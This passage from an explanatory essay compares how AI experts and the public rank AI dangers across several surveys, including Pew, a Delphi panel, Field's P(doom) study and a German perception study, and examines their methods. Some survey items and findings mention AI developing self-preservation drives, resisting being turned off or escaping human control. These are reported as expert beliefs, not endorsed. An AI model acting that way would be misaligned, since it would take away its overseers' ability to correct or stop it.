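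With pragmatic mitigations, the experts thought inequality and unemployment were more likely to lead to catastrophe than misalignment. They still gave five risks a probability of catastrophe above 10 percent. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were at 12 percent each, while power centralization and inequality and unemployment were at 11 percent each. Misalignment was at 9 percent, and competitive dynamics had fallen to 7 percent.

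One possible reason is that the experts think misalignment is easier to reduce than unemployment. A panelist described inequality as deeply rooted in economic and social systems, which suggests that better-designed AI would do little about it. Saeri and colleagues also point out that a risk with a higher starting value has further to fall, but that can't explain every difference. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, environmental harm and misalignment both started at 17 percent, but environmental harm fell by only 5 points while misalignment fell by about 8.

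The entries are also hard to compare directly because experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 participants, 125 claimed expertise in misalignment, 66 in inequality and unemployment, and 34 in environmental harm, so the severity ranking combines answers from partly different groups. If people tend to specialize in the dangers that worry them most, many of the ratings will be too high, and by different amounts. For example, a labor economist and an alignment researcher could each give their own subject the highest rating without having compared the two.

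### How $100 billion can count as a catastrophe

The panel's figures also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would a financial loss of more than $100 billion or comparably large harm to democracy, human rights or privacy. MIT FutureTech explains that experts were to rate each risk by its most severe type of harm, so a risk could count as catastrophic because of financial losses alone.

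This matters most for displacement. Two million workers who each lost a year's pay of $50,000 would together lose $100 billion. So would 400,000 workers with the same pay who lost their jobs at the start of the study's five years and never found others. That would be terrible for those workers, but few people would consider it comparable to a million deaths. Treating the two thresholds as equal implies that one death is as bad as a loss of $100,000.

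Some participants noticed the problem. PPC Land quotes a panelist who called the question "severely flawed" because small job losses already counted as substantial harm. In the panelist's example, 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 a year lose a year's work because of AI. Their losses would pass the $1 million threshold for substantial harm even if society gained overall. The scale counts the designers' losses, with no instruction to subtract their former clients' savings.

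The wording of the scale could also lead experts to different answers. Its top level for financial loss reads "Economic collapse to global economic collapse", followed by a range that starts at $100 billion. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year. An expert who went by the words would give unemployment a much lower probability of catastrophe than one who went by the number. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after six people tested the survey, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level.

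The financial threshold may not be the only reason inequality and unemployment stayed at 11 percent. Some experts may have been thinking of unrest or the collapse of democratic institutions, which also count as catastrophes. The 11 percent can't be read as the chance that AI-driven unemployment will kill a million people. Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. The low threshold and the format may both contribute to this, since people who divide 100 points among five boxes may be reluctant to leave one empty.

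A stricter definition gives much smaller numbers. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments in which a catastrophe had to kill, for example, 800 million people. Participants put the probability of that happening by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. Different people took part in the tournaments, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

### What the same experts named as their top concerns

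Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose, from the list of 24 risks, up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. This question is more similar to the one used for Anthropic's ranking of the public's fears, and it produced a different order from the severity ratings.

| Risk | Share of experts naming it among their top three | Among the five most severe? |
|---|---|---|
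| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | yes |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | yes |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | no |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | no |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | yes |

Nearly three quarters of the experts did not pick the most popular risk. If they had each picked three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5 percent of them, so the leading risks were only about twice as popular as chance would predict. PPC Land reports that 18 percent picked misalignment, which would be above average but outside the top five. That figure is uncertain because the site mislabels two other risks from the same list.

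The two lists differ most clearly on overreliance on AI, which came eighth among the experts' top concerns but twentieth on severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been influenced by vivid risks outside their own fields, or may care about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. The second explanation is plausible for overreliance. The scale covers deaths, financial losses, damaged infrastructure and violated rights, among other things, but not what a person loses when they can no longer write a letter or weigh an argument without a chatbot.

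Americans' second most common fear in Anthropic's survey, cognitive dependency, is much the same danger. The panel's top concerns suggest that experts and the public disagree about it less than the panel's severity ratings imply, in which it looks minor. Part of the apparent gap may therefore come from asking experts to apply a technical scale and asking the public what they fear.

The way the researchers divided up the list also affects the ranking. An expert worried about people's livelihoods could choose inequality and unemployment, power centralization, or "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which includes the disruption of creative and knowledge-based industries. An expert worried about losing control of AI could choose misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency, or risks from many AI systems interacting. With only three choices each, experts who share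 a broad concern may have split their votes between several narrow entries. Adding up the shares for related entries wouldn't fix this, because some experts may have chosen two or three of them and would be counted more than once. Job displacement might have ranked much higher if the survey had a single entry for "AI takes people's jobs".

### Who bears the harm and who should prevent it

The panel agreed more about who would suffer from AI's dangers. Saeri and colleagues asked the experts to rate how vulnerable seven types of people and organizations were to each risk, from 1 to 5. AI users, and people affected by AI without necessarily using it, typically received a 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers typically received a 3 or 4, because they could face lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage. Companies that provide computing power and data received about 2 for most risks. Among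 14 sectors of the economy, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable.

The ratings for responsibility were almost the reverse. The experts gave 4 or 5 to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, but 2 or 3 to affected members of the public. One expert argued that affected people lack the means to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible could make the harm worse.

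Experts agreed most about the extreme ratings. They reached consensus on 81 percent of the combinations they typically rated "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 percent of those they typically rated "moderately vulnerable". Some of this difference is arithmetic, because Saeri and colleagues counted a consensus only when most experts chose the median rating. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least half of them chose 5, while a median of 3 can come from people scattered across the whole scale.

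According to these ratings, the people harmed can do little to prevent it, while others make the decisions and collect much of the profit. Lack of control and unfairly distributed harm are two features of dread, so the experts evidently recognize features that tend to alarm the public. These features may not have raised the experts' own severity ratings, though, since the risk assessors of 1979 also recognized dread but didn't rate dreaded hazards higher.

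The responsibility ratings also help explain why the panel was so concerned. The experts held AI developers and governments mainly responsible, but only nine of them worked for a leading AI company and 12 for a government. Sjöberg's rule, which predicts low ratings from people who manage a risk themselves, therefore doesn't apply to most of the panel. A panel drawn from the safety teams of AI companies would be a better test of the rule.

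### AI as a tool or as an agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed a different set of experts, 111 people who build AI or study machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) Participants needed a year of professional experience in machine learning or at least one accepted paper. Field contacted 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and about 10 percent replied. Two thirds of the participants who stated their job were academics.

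Field asked respondents how strongly they agreed with nine statements about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the average answers to seven of them, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
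|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
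| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The averages in the safety researchers' column are all multiples of one-seventh, which implies that only seven people answered. The industry averages likewise fit a group of 14. If one safety researcher had switched from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the group's average would have risen by 0.57. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship program in which Field was working, so they may have read the same material and discussed it with one another.

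The groups are small, but their answers suggest where they disagree. Safety researchers and academics differ by only 0.36 points on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but by 1.64 points on whether people could simply turn off a misbehaving system and 1.32 points on whether AGI is too distant to worry about. The academics therefore seem to accept much of the argument about how misalignment could arise, but to doubt that it will happen soon or that humans would be unable to stop it.

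The industry group was the most inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, as one would expect from the surveys of nanotechnology developers. But it also disagreed more strongly than the other groups that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, with an average of 1.86. Across the whole sample, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

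Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that anyone can turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop self-preservation drives and want researchers to take catastrophic risks seriously. Saeri and colleagues' panelists were similarly divided over whether AI could have its own goals.

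The evidence for the two worldviews is a set of correlations between statements, which shows that certain beliefs tend to go together but not that experts fall into two separate camps. Height and weight are also correlated, but people don't split into one tall, heavy group and one short, light group. Many of Field's participants may hold a mixture of both views or have no firm opinion.

### Whether reading changes experts' minds

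Field also found that those who knew less about AI safety research were less worried. Only 21 percent of participants knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15 percent thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the others.

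Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the link is weak. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Worry may also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. The safety researchers in the sample know the terms and are worried, which by itself would produce some of the correlation.

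Field tested the question more directly with an experiment within the survey, randomly assigning each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings: an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on the dangers of new technologies, and a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* news article about preventing AI misuse, which didn't mention AGI or extinction. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading.

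Participants' answers moved slightly toward greater concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, yet no text had a clearly different effect from the others. Field takes this as a sign that the two worldviews are robust. But only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Participants also read only a few pages, so the experiment can't show whether months of study would change an expert's mind.

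Field didn't ask participants to rate misuse or displacement, so the survey shows how seriously they take misalignment but not how they rank it against other dangers. Some of their written comments do suggest a ranking. When asked about the greatest misconception about catastrophic risk, one participant said the pressing danger was corporations using AI unethically, not an evil AI. Another pointed to slow damage to society, including inequality caused by automation. These experts are skeptical about misalignment at least partly because they put another danger first, so a low rating for misalignment doesn't necessarily mean a lack of concern about AI.

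AI experts belong to several groups, so there is no single expert ranking to compare with the public's. Even within Saeri and colleagues' panel, the order depends on whether its members are asked about severity, the chance of catastrophe after reasonable precautions, or personal concern. Job loss leads the American list in a survey of fears, so the fairest comparison would be with AI researchers who answered the same question about the same list.

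## Surveys that put the same questions to both groups

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the answers that a national sample of 5,410 US adults and a group of 1,013 AI experts gave to the same questions in 2024. Pew defined experts as people living in the United States whose work relates to AI and who had presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences included NeurIPS, trade fairs, and meetings on fairness and ethics. Two thirds of the experts worked at universities and 21 percent at private companies; 40 percent were still students.

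The experts were much more enthusiastic about AI in general than the public was. Forty-seven percent of the experts and 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life, while 15 percent of the experts and 51 percent of the public were more concerned than excited. Even so, 56 percent of the experts and 58 percent of the public worried more that the US government would regulate AI too little than too much.

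### Pew's seven concerns

Pew also asked both groups how concerned they were about seven specific problems. The table combines the percentages who were "extremely" and "very" concerned, as listed in Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025). Because of rounding, some totals may differ from Pew's published ones by a point.

| Concern | Public | Experts | Public's rank | Experts' rank | Squared difference in rank |
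|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI misusing personal information | 70% | 59% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 7 | 4 | 9 |

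Experts and the public differ most over job loss, by 31 points, and next over human connection, by 20 points. Job loss ranked only sixth among the public's concerns in Pew's survey, narrowly behind two of the five above it, but first in Anthropic's survey a year later. The share of Americans worried about it was fairly similar in both surveys, at 56 and 64 percent, but a fear's rank always depends on what else people can choose from.

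Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, shows how closely the groups agree on order. To calculate it, rank the items within each group, subtract one group's rank from the other's for each item, and square the result so that positive and negative differences don't cancel out. The squares in the last column add up to 18. With n items and a difference in rank of d for each one, the correlation is

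$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.68$$

That is a little higher than the 0.59 between the League of Women Voters and the risk assessors in 1979, though seven items are too few for a precise comparison. Two random orders of seven items would agree at least this well more than 5 percent of the time.

Bias and inaccurate information account for 13 of the 18 points of disagreement between the two rankings. Without them, both groups rank the remaining five concerns in the same order. Job loss is the largest disagreement in the survey, but it adds only one point because it was already near the bottom of the public's list and could hardly rank lower on the experts'.

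The disagreement over bias may also be smaller than it looks. The public's last four concerns are within three points of one another, so bias could easily have come fourth instead of seventh. If those four shared a rank, the correlation would rise to 0.79. The choice of conferences may have mattered too, since people who attend meetings on algorithmic fairness are likely to worry about bias.

Roughly half of the gap between the two groups is a difference in their overall level of worry. Averaged over the seven concerns, 63 percent of the public and 52 percent of the experts were highly worried, a difference of 11 points. The squared gaps on the individual items add up to 1,703, and a uniform 11-point gap would account for 847 of that, or about half. The other half comes from items on which the gap was larger or smaller than 11 points, and job loss accounts for nearly half of that remainder.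 Even the remainder only partly reflects a difference in how the two groups rank the concerns. A list of concerns different from Pew's would give different shares.

### Job loss and new jobs

Pew Research Center also asked whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, both in the country as a whole and in particular occupations. Sixty-four percent of the public expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 39 percent of the experts. That difference could explain why the experts worried less, although they were no more optimistic than the public about the particular occupations.

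| Share expecting fewer jobs for | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| Factory workers | 67% | 60% |
| Journalists | 59% | 60% |
| Software engineers | 48% | 50% |
| Musicians | 45% | 35% |
| Teachers | 43% | 31% |
| Truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Mental health therapists | 29% | 27% |
| Medical doctors | 28% | 18% |
| Lawyers | 23% | 38% |
| Average | 45% | 45% |

Many experts evidently expect AI to eliminate jobs in these occupations without reducing the total number of jobs. Nineteen percent of the experts surveyed expected more jobs overall and 33 percent expected little difference, compared with 5 and 14 percent of the public. These experts may be counting on new kinds of work to replace the old, or on growth in occupations that Pew didn't list.

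Knowing how AI works helps someone judge whether it can drive a truck, but is much less help in judging whether a laid-off truck driver will find other work, which is a question for labor economists. The experts may also have been thinking of their own prospects, since 76 percent expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24 percent of the public. The experts' employment forecast doesn't fully explain their lack of concern, because someone who expects total employment to hold up can still worry about the drivers.

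### No question about misalignment

Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire* (2025) has no item on misalignment, loss of control or extinction among its seven concerns, so the data can't show where either group would have ranked misalignment. Both groups put impersonation, a clear case of misuse, above job loss, which is displacement, the public by 22 points and the experts by 40.

The closest questions were about how likely AI was to do certain things in the next 20 years. Thirty-five percent of the public and 20 percent of the experts thought it extremely or very likely that AI would "cause major harm to humans". The figures for AI that would "think on its own" were 40 and 25 percent. This suggests the public was at least as worried as the experts about extreme outcomes. But "major harm" could mean a war fought with AI weapons, and a machine could think on its own without harming anyone. These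 questions also measured likelihood, not concern, so the answers don't belong in the same ranking as the seven concerns.

Pew's results fit the prediction from nanotechnology research better than the prediction from Sjöberg's rule about risks that experts manage themselves. The experts were much less worried than the public about jobs and slightly more worried about inaccurate information, which they deal with in their work. Pew's survey does not test the two predictions on misalignment, where they differ most.

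Among people who gave an opinion, about two thirds of both the experts and the public expected AI to affect elections negatively. Across all respondents, the experts also looked more pessimistic on this question, with 61 percent expecting a negative effect compared with 50 percent of the public. But only 9 percent of the experts said they weren't sure, compared with 23 percent of the public. One group can therefore look more worried because its members are more willing to give an opinion.

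### AI researchers and the British public

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the answers of 4,260 AI researchers to a survey run in June and July 2024. The team, based at University College London, invited people who had written papers on AI and related subjects in a large online repository. It took some of its questions from a 2023 survey of the UK public by the Office for National Statistics.

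Both groups chose from the same list of ways AI could negatively affect people's lives. They agreed on the top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without their consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth. Pew found that the American public was more worried than experts about human connection, so the two surveys disagree on which group cares more about it. But the surveys differ in their countries, lists and questions, and an item can rank fourth in a group even if few people in it chose it.

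The groups disagreed far more about benefits. Less than 1 percent of the researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36 percent of the public. Nine percent of the researchers and 28 percent of the public thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The researchers still thought it more important for society to debate AI's risks than its benefits, according to UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey.

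The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries and the public sample came only from the UK. Of the researchers who named a country, only 11 percent worked in the UK. O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between their answers and those of the other researchers, but with roughly 400 people, the check could have missed differences of several points. It also didn't cover the public in other countries, and people in China or India might not put the same three harms first. The public answered in 2023 and the researchers in 2024, so some of the gap could also reflect a year of news about AI.

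### One thing that worries researchers most

The researchers also answered an open question about what worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The table shows the four most common categories and three others relevant to the comparison.

| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
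| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The team's "malicious use" category is closest to what psychologists and survey researchers in this field usually mean by misuse, but it isn't clearly separated from "incorrect use". One answer filed under incorrect use describes AI as a powerful tool that could be "misused in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment and that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant.

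Existential risk fell outside the top ten, and O'Donovan and colleagues present its 3 percent share as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive. That figure depends partly on how they categorized the answers. Misalignment, broadly defined, covers both "alignment and control" and much of "existential risk". Together these categories account for between 4.0 and 7.4 percent of the answers, depending on how many were in both. At the upper end, misalignment would be about level with jobs, and both would still rank below deliberate misuse. Karanam similarly notes that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

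A small share of first choices doesn't show that researchers think a danger is improbable, either. Suppose 1,000 researchers all believe that AI is certain to increase fraud and has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. If 970 of them find fraud more worrying because it is already happening, only 3 percent will name extinction. A researcher could also name extinction while giving it a one-in-a-thousand chance, because it would be so much worse than anything else. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study also differed widely in their top choices, but as a group they gave every risk on the list at least a 5 percent chance of becoming a catastrophe.

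A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues included a question asking for the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. O'Donovan and colleagues object that such questions hide how uncertain and divided researchers are and treat them as if they could foresee the future. That is a reasonable criticism of the forecasts, but an open question about worry still doesn't measure how probable researchers think an outcome is. Both surveys can accurately report what researchers think.

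Researchers' open answers also varied with whether they agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, as about half did. Those who agreed were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment (5 percent compared with 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent compared with 10 percent). The public survey had no matching open question, so the surveys don't show whether the UK public would have named extinction more or less often than the researchers did.

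### Seeing high risks and high benefits together

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) compared 2,352 AI scientists with members of the US public, using a statistical technique that groups people with similar patterns of answers about AI's risks and benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 40.9 percent of the scientists and 21.2 percent of the public were "ambivalent", meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits. The scientists were also more often positive (20.6 against 4.4 percent) and less often skeptical (9.5 against 25.3 percent).

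An earlier version of the study, in Bao's *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives each group's average answers. Participants rated how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (certain).

| AI will … | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| give some people too much power | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| displace workers by automating their jobs | 5.0 | 5.1 |
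| threaten personal liberties | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| worsen societal inequalities | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| change what it means to be human | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| improve individuals' health | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| strengthen the US economy | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| help fight terrorism threats | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| increase national security | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| reduce bias in human decision-making | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The two groups rated the five risks almost the same, averaging 4.6 each, and ranked them in almost the same order. The scientists thought AI about as likely to displace workers as the public did. On the five benefits, the scientists averaged 4.8 and the public 3.9.

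This helps explain why Pew found a 36-point gap when it asked whether people were more concerned or more excited, but an average gap of only 11 points on the specific concerns. To answer the first question, people have to weigh their worries against their hopes. A scientist who expects AI to displace many workers may still be more excited than concerned because they also expect it to cure diseases, while someone who expects the same displacement without the cures will be more concerned. Much of the gap in overall concern therefore seems to come from disagreement about AI's benefits, and surveys that measure only the overall balance exaggerate how much the groups disagree about its dangers.

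The public answered in 2020 and the scientists in the spring of 2022, so opinions could have shifted between the two surveys, and both predate ChatGPT. The ratings measure likelihood, whereas Pew asked about concern, so the results aren't directly comparable with Pew's. As in Pew's survey, none of the items describes an AI system escaping human control.

### Who answered the surveys

Most of the experts invited to these surveys didn't take part. Bao reports a response rate of 8 percent, and Pew Research Center reports 12 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited, but they analyzed answers from only 4,260, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Pew's public sample has a cumulative response rate of 3 percent, counting recruitment and dropouts. Pew could weight that sample to match the US population on age, education,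 race and other traits, but it couldn't do the same for the experts because no census of AI experts exists.

A low response rate biases a survey's results if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. Researchers who enjoy debating AI's effects on society may be more likely to open a survey on the topic, and those who find the subject overblown may delete the invitation. Pew got very few answers from experts at first. It then rewrote the invitation to be more appealing and to stress the topic, and added a $25 gift card, which could also attract people with little interest in the debate. The other two surveys offered no payment.

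Bao looked for signs of self-selection by comparing people who responded to the first invitation with those who responded only after one or more reminders. The two groups were similar in age, gender, job title and attention to news, though not in research field. This is mildly reassuring, but the check couldn't include people who never responded, and it compared backgrounds and news habits rather than views on AI.

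Some of the findings could hold even with substantial self-selection. For the experts on Pew's list to be as worried about job loss as the public, about 60 percent of those who didn't respond would have to be highly worried, compared with 25 percent of those who did, which is hard to believe. The experts' greater concern about inaccurate information, which contributes to the disagreement over how to rank the dangers, is much more sensitive to self-selection. It would disappear if 65 percent of the nonrespondents were highly worried instead of 70 percent.

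The experts also differ from the public in sex and age. Seventy-four percent of Pew's experts were men, but this explains little of the difference in general concern. Among men alone, 46 percent of the public and 11 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 35 points compared with 36 overall. Age explains more of the difference, since 40 percent of the experts were under 30 and the gap in that age group was 22 points.

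Race may also matter. Half of the experts were Asian, and only 28 percent of Asian adults in the public sample were more concerned than excited, compared with 54 percent of white adults. If the public had the experts' racial makeup, roughly 39 percent would be more concerned, which would cut the gap to about 24 points. This estimate is crude, partly because the figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers. These adjustments can't be added together, since the same people may be both young and Asian. They also leave out education, even though 86 percent of the experts had a postgraduate degree. Still, a sizable part of the difference in the level of concern may have little to do with expertise, so Rowe and Wright's old objection clearly applies to AI.

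Where the experts worked made less difference than the nanotechnology surveys would suggest. In Pew's survey, 12 percent of the experts at companies and 15 percent of those at universities were more concerned than excited, a gap that chance could easily explain. They differed much more over trust. Sixty percent of the university experts had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of the company experts. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers at companies were, if anything, slightly more likely than others to name jobs as their greatest worry (9 percent versus 7 percent).

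## Which perceived features go with high rankings

To learn why one danger seems worse than another, researchers need the same people to rate each danger in several ways, as in the psychometric studies of the 1970s. For AI, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025) comes closest to providing such ratings from both experts and the public. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate statements about what AI might do or become within ten years. A later version, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), appeared in *AI & Society*.

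### What the two groups rated

The list had 71 scenarios, ranging from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated 15 of them, chosen at random, on six-point scales. They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it would be for them personally, how harmful it would be for society, how useful it would be, and whether it would be positive or negative if it came true. Brauner and colleagues call the last rating "value". They left harm to society out of the analysis because the answers closely followed those on personal risk, and they converted all the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100.

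The team invited about 450 AI researchers and asked them to pass the invitation on. Respondents counted as experts if they had at least a basic knowledge of AI and had worked in the field for more than a year. Of the 119 experts, most lived in Germany, 93 were men, and fewer than half described themselves as an "expert" or a "recognized authority". The public sample was older, with a median age of 51 compared with 36.5 for the experts. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, reports that the survey took place in early 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, so both groups' views may have changed since.

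| Average over all scenarios | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, though on average even they rated the scenarios slightly negative. But the two groups ranked the scenarios in a similar order. Across the 71 scenarios, the experts' average ratings correlate with the public's at 0.73 for likelihood and 0.86 for value, and the published averages give a correlation of about 0.80 for risk. The true agreement may be higher, because only about 25 experts rated each scenario, and random error in their averages lowers the correlation. An expert average for a single scenario could easily be off by 20 points, compared with about 7 for a public average.

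Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much each person's view of AI's overall value depended on the risks and benefits they saw:

$$\text{value} \approx c + b_R \times \text{risk} + b_B \times \text{benefit}$$

The weight on risk was −0.36 for the public and −0.20 for the experts, and the weight on benefit was 0.70 for the public and 0.62 for the experts. If two people saw the same benefit but one saw 10 points more risk, that person's value rating would be 3.6 points lower on average among the public and 2 points lower among experts. Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for 82 percent of the variation in value among the public but only 55 percent among the experts, so the experts' overall judgments either depended more on other things or were noisier.

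Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts weigh risks less heavily than the public does, but this difference explains almost none of the 16-point gap in average value. Putting the public's average risk and benefit ratings into the experts' equation gives about −20, almost exactly the public's own average. The gap therefore comes almost entirely from how much risk and benefit each group saw, with benefit accounting for roughly three quarters of it. This fits Bao's finding that American scientists and the public rated AI's risks similarly but disagreed about its benefits.

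The difference in weights also nearly disappears when the analysis compares scenarios instead of people, which is the comparison that matters for explaining a ranking. The weight on risk is then −0.50 for the public and −0.48 for the experts, so a scenario's risk lowers its value about equally in both groups.

### Misalignment, misuse and job loss in the ratings

Four of the scenarios correspond closely to the three dangers. The table gives the public's rating first and the experts' second.

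| AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −24 / −33 | −46 / −51 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −29 / −76 | −43 / −81 |
| is misused by criminals | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −27 / −62 | −66 / −92 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 / 57 | 49 / 46 | −14 / 13 | −34 / 3 |

Both the public and the experts gave criminal misuse the highest risk rating of all 71 scenarios. The public ranked loss of control eighth and job loss eighteenth. The experts ranked job loss sixteenth and loss of control eighteenth, but their ratings for these two were too close to show which they considered riskier.

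The groups disagreed about misalignment mainly because they disagreed about how likely it was. The public thought humans would probably lose control of AI within ten years, and the experts thought they would not. Both groups thought AI was unlikely to destroy humanity, but the experts thought it much less likely than the public did. Both groups rated both outcomes as bad.

Part of this disagreement may come from how the public used the scale. The public's average ratings were closer to the middle than the experts', which makes any very unlikely event look likelier. A line fitted through all 71 scenarios predicts that the public would rate the destruction of humanity at about −43, given the experts' −76, and loss of control at about −14. This tendency could therefore explain more than half of the gap on extinction, but only about a quarter of the gap on loss of control. So the public does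 seem to have expected more trouble keeping AI under control than the experts did.

Both groups thought AI would probably destroy many jobs, and they gave this nearly the same risk rating. But the public rated it clearly negative, while the experts rated it neutral, perhaps because some of them were thinking of new jobs or of tedious work that nobody would have to do any more. The experts thought AI was more likely than not to create many jobs (16), and the public thought the opposite (−31). This may partly explain the large gap over job loss that Pew found in the United States.

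Some of the ratings are hard to take literally. The public rated AI destroying humanity as slightly less bad than AI deciding on hiring, promotions and terminations (−46). It also rated the personal risk at 49 for AI destroying many jobs, but at only 15 for "AI threatens my professional future". Many participants apparently answered the question about personal risk with society in mind. Others may have answered without much thought, or refused to take extinction seriously. Brauner and colleagues suggest that the experts' wider range of ratings reflects a more differentiated view of AI, but careless answers from the public would produce the same contrast, although the team excluded people who failed an attention check or finished in less than a third of the typical time.

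### Risk ratings and likelihood

Across all 71 scenarios, perceived risk barely correlated with perceived likelihood (0.15 for the public and 0.04 for the experts). This is less surprising given that the list includes both hopes and fears. People who expect AI to improve their health, for example, have no reason to call that risky just because they think it is likely.

The pattern changes for the scenarios people disliked, where the experts' risk ratings followed likelihood more closely than the public's did. Across the 16 scenarios that the experts gave a value of −40 or lower, average risk ratings correlate with likelihood ratings at about 0.82 for the experts and 0.59 for the public. The public also rated 16 scenarios that low, though not all the same ones, and across those the correlations are about 0.82 for the experts and 0.35 for the public. With so few scenarios, the difference between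 the groups could be partly chance. Still, it resembles the 1979 result, in which risk assessors' ratings followed expected deaths and lay people's ratings depended more on what kind of disaster they had in mind.

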